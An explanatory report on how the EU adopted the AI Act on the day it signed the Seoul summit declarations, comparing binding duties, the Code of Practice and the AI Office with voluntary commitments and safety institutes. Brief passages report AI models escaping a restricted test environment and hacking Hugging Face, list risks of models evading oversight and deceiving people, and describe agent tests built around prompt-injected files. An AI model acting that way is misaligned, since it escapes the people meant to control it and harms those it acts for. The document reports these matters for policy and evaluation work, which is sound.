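# The European Union at the AI Seoul Summit and the Final Adoption of the AI Act

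## What the Council's records show about 21 May 2024

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others according to their risk, and places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. The Council of the EU, in which ministers of the 27 member states adopt laws, gave the Act final approval in Brussels on 21 May 2024. That same day, the EU joined ten countries in the Seoul Declaration, a non-binding political statement on AI, at a summit organised by South Korea and the United Kingdom. On 22 May, it joined 27 countries in the summit's Ministerial Statement, which is also non-binding.

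EU officials contrasted Europe's binding rules with the summit's voluntary commitments. The Council's own papers are a good place to start testing that contrast, because its staff prepared both the law and the Seoul texts for the same meeting.

### The institutions, the law and the summits

The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually drafts proposals for EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU must then agree on a single text. Two other bodies have similar names. The European Council brings together heads of state and government and does not pass laws. The Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with many members outside the EU.

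Ministers handle only the last stage of the Council's work. Working parties of national officials first go through drafts line by line. The member states' ambassadors to the EU, who sit in the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), then settle what they can. Anything they agree on goes to ministers as an 'A' item, which ministers adopt without discussion.

The AI Act took a little over three years to reach its final vote, in the Council. According to the Council of the EU's press release *AI Act* (2024), the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023. The Parliament voted for the agreed text on 13 March 2024.

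The summits began much more recently, when the UK held the first, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul was the follow-up six months later. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024) reported that South Korea's president Yoon Suk-yeol and the British prime minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session by video link on 21 May. The next day, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*.

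The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) opens with a list of signatories that names France, Germany and Italy separately from the EU. The other 24 member states took part in the Declaration only through the EU's signature, so their governments could influence the wording only through the Council's procedure.

### The 4024th meeting

Telecommunications ministers met at ten in the morning on 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024) lists this as the Council's 4024th meeting. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) show that ministers adopted the agenda and then approved two lists of 'A' items, one of non-legislative matters and one of laws. The list of laws contained the AI Act and four acts on electricity and gas markets.

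The Council adopted the AI Act by approving the Parliament's position at first reading under Article 294(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that provision, if the Council accepts the Parliament's text unchanged, the text becomes law in that wording without a second reading. The minutes also give the Act's legal basis as Article 16 of the treaty, on the protection of personal data, and Article 114, on the internal market. The Act is therefore in large part a law about products on a market, which became one of Austria's complaints.

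The minutes list no state as voting against the Act. This suggests that none did, because the same minutes record Hungary's votes against three of the four energy laws: the directive on electricity market design and the regulation and directive on gas and hydrogen. Hungary explained in writing that it opposed the electricity directive because the article on price crises, in its view, left it too little freedom to hold household prices below cost. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024), a news brief from the same day, also reported that ministers approved the Act unanimously. Laws of this type need only a qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 states, provided they represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

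No one debated the AI Act that day. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024), a public summary of the meeting, lists the Act among the items without discussion, although the Belgian minister Petra De Sutter called the day historic because of it. The ambassadors had also cleared the Act as a non-discussion item on 15 May, and all negotiations had ended months before.

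Ministers discussed how to apply the digital laws they had recently passed. They looked for ways to enforce those laws consistently and to work with companies, with European competitiveness and security in mind. They also approved conclusions on future digital policy and on cybersecurity, and talked about digital skills over lunch. Under other business, the Commission told them that negotiations had finished on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the Seoul texts, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it.

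### What France and Austria put on record

Two governments attached written statements to the Act. These show where its supporters already disagreed about what it should become, although such statements do not change a law.

France welcomed the Act and wanted its implementation to favour innovation and form part of a wider strategy for European AI companies. It also expected the Commission to honour the declaration it had made to the ambassadors on 2 February 2024, and listed three of its elements. Expert groups and consultations were to keep the Act from duplicating sector-specific rules. A template was to set how much detail companies must publish about the data used to train general-purpose models, while protecting business secrets and letting copyright holders exercise their rights. Implementation was to be "flexible and future-proof", with updates as technology changes, in particular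 to the parameters used to classify general-purpose models.

The last request matters most for a comparison with voluntary commitments. A model's classification determines how heavy its provider's duties are, and a government that voted for the Act asked, on the day it was adopted, that the classification stay adjustable. There is a sensible case for this, since a fixed technical threshold soon becomes outdated. But how far the Act constrains the most capable models would then depend on later decisions as well as on the text that ministers adopted.

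Austria's statement, which is much longer, takes the opposite position and mostly concerns the police and personal data. Austria doubted that a market regulation was the right place to set limits on law enforcement. It found the exceptions for "real-time" remote biometric identification too broad. These exceptions allow the police, in certain cases, to use systems that recognise people in public places as they pass. The Act treats remote biometric identification from recorded material as a high-risk use, which is legal under conditions, but Austria wanted it prohibited, along with emotion recognition and systems that sort people into categories by their biometric data.

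Austria's remaining objections were more technical. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision. Participants are exempt from certain fines. Austria thought this conflicted with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has no such exemption and leaves fines to independent authorities. Austria also considered the permission to reuse personal data inside sandboxes too vague to serve as a legal basis, and objected that it ignored the principle of collecting no more data than necessary. It also thought the Commission's power to extend the list of high-risk uses was too narrow to protect consumers. Connected products and virtual assistants would fit none of the list's eight headings, so the Commission could not add them even if they turned out to be dangerous.

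Austria still did not vote against the Act. In the minutes, only the statements show that the 27 governments did not fully agree on it. One wanted it applied less strictly, and another thought it permitted too much.

### How the Seoul texts went through the Council

The EU has a procedure for non-binding instruments, its term for international texts that create no legal obligations. The procedure is based on arrangements that the secretaries-general of the Commission, the Council and the EU's diplomatic service agreed in December 2017. Normally, the Council first authorises the Commission to negotiate and later approves the finished text.

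The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024), a note of 13 May, records that on 8 May the Commission asked for permission to sign three documents for the EU: the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement, and a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. The Commission combined the two steps for Seoul because the organisers had told it only at a late stage that there would be documents to sign.

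Also on 8 May, the Commission showed drafts of all three texts to the working party on telecommunications, where the member states' officials could discuss them and send written comments. The working party met by video conference that afternoon, according to the register entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Information from the Commission to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). Five days later the Commission submitted final versions, revised in response to the comments. The note does not identify the changes, and outsiders could not compare the versions because the three texts were marked LIMITE, which restricts a Council document's circulation.

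The ambassadors took up the request on 15 May. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024) of their meeting lists the AI Act as item 16 and the Seoul request as item 17, both under the heading for items without discussion. Under the request, the Council would agree that the Commission "negotiates and signs" the three texts, combining both steps of the usual procedure in one decision. The Council would also accept that the wording might still change before the summit closed, as long as the changes did not affect "the substance and intent of the EU positions". This gave the Commission some flexibility, which it needed if the other governments were still negotiating.

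Final approval was planned for the meeting of 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Provisional List of 'A' Items* (2024), an addition to the agenda dated 17 May, has the Seoul request under non-legislative activities and the AI Act directly below it under legislative deliberations. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agenda* (2024) of the same day gives the final non-legislative list the number 9874/24. The minutes and the Council of the EU's *List of Adopted 'A' Items* (2024) both show that ministers adopted everything on that list, but these documents give only the list's number, not its items. The Council's public summary of the meeting does not mention the summit. The subject returned to the working party on 3 June, with a Commission debriefing scheduled in the Council of the EU's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2024).

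Negotiations on the AI Act had taken three years, while approval of the Seoul summit texts was scheduled for 13 days after the Commission's request. In the last week, both went through ambassadors and ministers without discussion. The Act appeared on a public list, unlike the Seoul request, because the EU treaties require the Council to deliberate on laws in public.

The process was this rushed only for Seoul. For the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to take part, and the Council authorised negotiations on 2 December. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), the working party then discussed drafts three times in January. The final text arrived on 4 February, six days before the summit, and the Council's secretariat proposed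 that governments approve it in writing, without a meeting. For New Delhi in February 2026, the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) is labelled "2nd step", so authorisation and endorsement were again separate stages. It went to national delegations on 13 February, also six days before the summit was due to open. Member states had more time to shape the EU's mandate for Paris than for Seoul, though in all three cases they received the finished text within about a week of the summit.

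### Whether anyone chose the date

The Council's papers give no sign that the EU timed the Act's adoption to match the summit, and the order of the documents suggests coincidence. The Austrian Parliament's *Liste der A-Punkte* (2024), an index of the meeting's papers, includes a Council document of 19 April that already refers to a meeting of these ministers on 21 May. By 6 May the AI Act and the four energy laws were on the first draft of the agenda, the Council of the EU's *Provisional List of 'A' Items* (2024), which had no item on Seoul. The Commission's request came two days later.

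This evidence is not conclusive, because the late notice concerned the documents for signature, and officials may well have known the summit's dates earlier and foreseen the overlap. But the Act was in the same position as any law awaiting a formal vote, and it moved through the Council alongside energy laws unrelated to Seoul.

The Seoul request had to be approved before the summit, which left few meetings to choose from. Any group of ministers can pass an 'A' item; employment and social policy ministers, for example, authorised the Paris negotiations in December 2024. The Seoul request therefore did not have to go to telecommunications ministers, but their meeting was the natural choice because it dealt with the right subject and fell on the summit's first day.

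### From adoption to entry into force

The vote of 21 May completed the Act's passage through the institutions, but the Act did not yet bind anyone. The presidents of the Parliament and of the Council still had to sign it, and the EU had to publish it in its Official Journal. It would enter into force twenty days after publication and, with some exceptions, apply two years after that. In its press release, the Council expected publication "in the coming days", but the presidents did not sign the Act until 13 June, and the Official Journal published it on 12 July, more than seven weeks after the vote. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, ten weeks after the EU had endorsed the Seoul texts.

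## What the EU signed in Seoul compared with what the AI Act requires

The Declaration's eleven signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Eight of them already worked together on AI in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the Seoul texts, lists 27 countries besides the EU as signatories of the next day's Ministerial Statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain signed the Statement individually, while the other 22 EU member states took part only through the Commission's signature. China signed neither text.

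### What the governments promised

EU laws impose duties with the word "shall", which appears in neither the Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. In the Declaration, the leaders "recognize", "support", "call for", "advocate" and "look forward to". They use "will" once, to promise to include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations about AI governance. They "welcome" their own annexed statement on safety science, but only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary promises that 16 companies made at the summit. In diplomatic language, noting a document is weaker than welcoming it and does not amount to endorsement.

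The ministers used the word "committed" four times in their Statement, but only in the parts on innovation and inclusivity. They are committed, for example, to easier access to AI resources for small companies and to AI education. In the part on safety, they "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models), but set no date and do not specify what a framework must contain. They "plan to" share best practices and test data "as appropriate". They also "encourage" companies and others to promote accountability by "seeking to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy" harm, but do not require them to do so.

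A government could therefore sign both texts without changing its policy. The same was true of the EU, although its forthcoming law already went further than either text.

The passages on governance frameworks suited the EU well. The leaders considered it important for countries' frameworks to be interoperable and to follow a "risk-based approach", as the AI Act does with its stricter rules for riskier uses. Interoperable frameworks fit together, so that a company can, for instance, use the same test results in several countries. But a country that relied entirely on voluntary guidance could support the wording as easily as the EU could, because it does not favour laws over guidance.

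In the same paragraph of the Declaration, the leaders backed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 agreed in October 2023 under Japan's presidency, and said that they "continue to focus on supporting" its use in practice. The code is voluntary and lists actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models for risks, sharing information about incidents and investing in security. These actions closely resemble the binding duties that the AI Act, which the EU adopted on the same day as the Declaration, places on providers of the most capable models.

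### Severe risks and thresholds

The Ministerial Statement is most specific about what dangerous models might be able to do. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model could pose such risks if it had the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

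The ministers did not define how much help with a weapon would be "meaningful", or say how a tester would measure it. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued as the summit ended, described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The Statement is weaker, since it contains a plan to identify thresholds and an ambition to have proposals ready for consideration, but does not say that governments would share or apply the thresholds.

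The governments do not appear to have published a joint proposal on thresholds before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and the statement the EU signed there sets no thresholds. The proposal was the only item in the Ministerial Statement's safety programme for which governments had set themselves both a specific output and a deadline. In the meantime, the companies were left to set thresholds.

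### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the first day of the summit, and the EU is not a party to them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the 16 signatories included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

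The companies promised to assess their models' risks throughout the lifecycle and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post that reproduces parts of the text, also includes promises about internal governance. Companies would assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work and be suitably transparent to outsiders about their approach.

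The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is stronger than anything the governments signed, but its force depends on where each company sets its threshold. Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of severe risk, although they had pledged to take input from governments and other outside parties. Each company would define severe risk for its own models and publish the result before the Paris summit. A company with a lax threshold could therefore keep the promise and still release a model that a stricter competitor would hold back.

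This arrangement was defensible in 2024 because ministers acknowledged that they needed more empirical data on certain risks, and developers knew their own models best. A common threshold fixed in May 2024 might have been wrong, and the AI Act's threshold shows how quickly such a figure can become outdated.

### The Act's threshold

The Act identifies the most capable general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. If training uses more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 116 days to reach that total. The European Commission has estimated that training such a model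 costs tens of millions of euros.

Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, may contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

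Ministers in Seoul wanted thresholds for risks and capabilities. Computation is a much cruder measure because it reflects the work that went into a model rather than what the model can do. But a company can estimate it before the model exists, and a regulator can check the estimate without first agreeing on how to test for dangerous abilities.

The EU has since had trouble keeping the figure up to date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. France had asked for this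 kind of adjustment on the day of the vote. Unless the threshold is updated, duties designed for a handful of models will apply to many that are no longer near the frontier.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu then lists four further duties for the provider, in addition to the obligations for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The following table compares the four duties with the nearest wording in the Seoul texts.

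| Subject | What the EU signed in Seoul | What a provider must do under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ministers recognise their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave |
| Reducing risk | Ministers "acknowledge the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, from development to use |
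| Incidents | Joint steps by governments "may include" monitoring harms and safety incidents | Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models |
| Security | Joint steps "may include" promoting suitable research security practices | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks |
| Penalty for failure | None | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

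The Seoul texts mostly describe possible cooperation between governments, while the Act sets obligations for companies. They also cover different dangers. Systemic risk in the Act includes serious harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm could spread widely. A model might therefore pose systemic risk even if it stays under human control and doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

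The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market even if they are established elsewhere, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It can also cover models that a company doesn't sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models used in internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The ministers in Seoul, by contrast, had confined their own role to frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models.

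The Act's first major revision left these duties unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But it did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold, the notification rule and the duties of model providers, or Article 101 on fines.

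### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU in December 2026. The company does not test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments apply only if the company signed them, regardless of the amount of computation. If it did, it should have published a safety framework with its own thresholds, assessed the model before release, and held the model back if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. It has probably broken its promise by skipping the test. Journalists, customers and governments can criticise it, and its reputation may suffer, but the Commitments provide for no fine and give nobody the power to inspect or withdraw the model.

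The Act imposes duties on the company whether or not it has signed a voluntary text. Its model was trained with five times the threshold amount of computation, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Companies usually plan training runs of this size in advance, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission may begin before training does. The company can argue that this model is not dangerous enough to qualify. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the company must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Releasing the model without testing for an obvious and severe risk would very likely breach the duty to evaluate.

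The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The calculation uses the previous financial year's turnover:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

Because this is more than €15 million, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days of the company's turnover. The fixed amount of €15 million would be the maximum only for a company with a turnover below €500 million. The €600 million maximum also applies if the company gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to the model for an evaluation.

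An actual fine could be much lower. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and must keep the penalty proportionate. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In urgent cases, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. To do so, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the Commission's power to enforce the rules for model providers from 2 August 2026, so the example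 falls within that period.

### How the Code of Practice connects them

The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of this gap with practices that several companies had already promised in Seoul. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* states that the chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced ones.

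A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety and security framework, much like those described in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The company divides each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers it will accept. It then evaluates the model and judges, with a margin for error, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. These cover, in some form, all the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul.

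The Code differs from the Seoul commitments in its legal setting. A signatory to the Code sends its framework to the AI Office, along with a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. If the company follows the Code, it can use this to show that it complies with the Act. If it departs from its framework, the AI Office can judge its conduct against that document. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account the commitments a company made under a code.

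The Code's publication requirements are in one respect weaker than what the companies promised in Seoul. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office sees more than the public does.

Signing the Code remains voluntary, but providers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Act originally also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The 2026 revision replaced the paragraph containing that power, and under the new version the Commission only assesses whether a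 code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

The Code also keeps a weakness of the Seoul model, because companies still write their own frameworks and most of their own risk tiers. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society organisations and their supporters complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like computing use and test results. The criticism is fair, because a legal duty to set thresholds constrains a company little if the regulator cannot tell whether the thresholds are sensible or the measurements correct.

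### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, a web page it updates, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic and Cohere.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Google signed the whole Code but warned that the Act could have unintended consequences.

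Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Of the 16 companies that made the original commitments in Seoul, the Commission lists eight as signatories of the full Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed part of it. The other seven, including Meta, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted the voluntary commitments but not the Code. Some of them may not offer a model in the EU that passes the threshold, but any that does has the same duties as the signatories and faces the same maximum fine.

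## The AI Office among the AI safety institutes

The AI Office supervises any of these companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, but it had barely been set up when the EU signed the Seoul texts. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, which took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the AI Act did. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), preparations for the Act had to start as soon as possible.

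### The Office in May 2024

The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency, and it follows that department's annual management plan. DG CONNECT had to find officials for the Office among its own staff and pay for other employees by moving money within an existing EU programme.

The decision required the Office to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI, do similar work. But the Office also had to investigate possible breaches of the law, which the institutes usually do not do, and promote the use of AI and Europe's competitiveness.

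The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May, a week after the summit ended. The European Commission's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* lists five units, including one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The safety unit was to identify the systemic risks of very capable models, look for ways to reduce them, and work out how to test for them. The other three dealt mostly with research funding, beneficial uses and innovation policy.

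Kroet reported in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (2024) that the Office would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. The new units started work on 16 June under Sioli, a Commission official since 1997. Agence Europe reported in *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) that the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser.

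So on 21 May, when the EU signed a statement on AI safety science, its own safety unit had not yet opened.

### The Statement of Intent

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published in full, records the leaders' "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. The leaders qualified information sharing with "as appropriate" and evaluation work with "where appropriate", so each government could decide how much to disclose.

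The signatories also had a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not name the partners, give the network any tasks beyond advancing the science, or set a start date. As with the risk thresholds, the UK government's announcement went further than the text. *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* said the signatories had "committed" to launching a network of publicly backed institutions similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute. It named those of the United States, Japan and Singapore as examples, but not the AI Office.

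The agreed wording left more room for a regulator. The leaders commended "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes" that support safety research, testing "and/or" guidance, so a body could qualify by doing only one of these. The Declaration itself mentions "supervisory bodies", and the Ministerial Statement refers to "other relevant institutions". Whether the EU asked for these phrases is not publicly known, but they suited the EU because a text about safety institutes alone would have left it without an obvious body to send.

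### How the Office differed from the UK and US institutes

The UK institute was part of the government's science and technology department, and the US institute was part of NIST, a standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Neither had a law of its own or any power to demand information from a company or keep a model off the market. They tested models with the developers' consent. In August 2024, for example, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release.

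The AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers, most of which the Office exercises on its behalf. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if this material is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if a systemic risk needs investigating. The Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and bring in independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the market. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that officials may also interview company staff during an investigation.

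But the Office could not use any of these powers until 2 August 2026. For the network's first 20 months, the Office therefore had no legal right to examine a model and, like the institutes, depended on what companies chose to show it.

None of the three bodies was independent of its government. The Office's position is the most delicate, because it investigates companies from inside a department that also promotes their industry. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, but the Office follows the Commission's internal procedures, and the Commission decides on fines.

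The UK and US institutes also recruited faster than the AI Office. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* noted that the UK institute had hired people with over 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI companies within three months of its founding. The US institute had appointed the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety about as quickly. The Office's two main scientific posts were still empty more than 100 days after its creation.

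Around the end of 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 people at the Office, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. He put the UK institute's staff at more than 150, all working on the safety of advanced AI.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave several reasons for the gap. The UK institute started with £100 million, while the Office had €46.5 million. The Office can hire only EU citizens, has rigid pay scales, takes months to hire, and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

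### Whether a regulator belongs in a scientific network

Companies give the institutes access to their models voluntarily and can withdraw it. A developer that shows the UK institute an unreleased model may be less open if it expects the results to reach an office that can help fine it. The institutes might then learn less than they would without the EU in the network. Their researchers might also hesitate to discuss uncertain or embarrassing findings with AI Office staff who may have to act on them.

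Confidentiality rules may also prevent the Office from sharing valuable evidence about a model with its partners. Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission to protect the business secrets it obtains. The Commission can share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement, but an institute that does not regulate anyone may not fall under that provision.

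The main argument for including a regulator is that voluntary access lasts only as long as the company agrees to it. The EU met this problem in 2026, when news about Anthropic's Mythos model led Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, to ask whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that from August 2026 requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models "will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Until then, access was voluntary. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but no law required it to.

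That argument is convincing for models on the market but weaker for models still in development, where the institutes' voluntary agreements can be more useful. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times analysis which found it unclear whether the EU could act on the breach, because the Act mostly does not cover companies' pre-release tests. An institute with early access might learn about a dangerous ability before release, when the Office's powers are uncertain.

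### The network's joint tests

The network met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but did not join separately, so France is the only EU country with its own seat.

The members have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot completed in time for the San Francisco meeting. The EU took part in both later exercises, but the United States is not among the participants in either.

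The second exercise covered ten languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the participants wanted to know whether models' safeguards hold in different languages and whether an AI model can judge the answers as well as a person. Singapore's institute ran all the tests. The participating institutes then reviewed the answers in their own languages and checked the AI judge's verdicts.

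The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Commission and eight national bodies as participants. The UK institute led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore's led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

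For fraud and leaks, the testers assembled 158 tasks, half on each risk, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were ordinary tasks that an agent could easily get wrong, such as posting several tweets from a file when one of them included a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

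Two models acted as agents, and two others judged the full record of each attempt as a pass or a fail. Human annotators then judged the attempts themselves. The pass rate was the share of tasks that the humans marked as passed. The discrepancy rate was the share on which the humans and an AI judge disagreed. A high discrepancy rate would mean testers could not safely leave the judging to a model.

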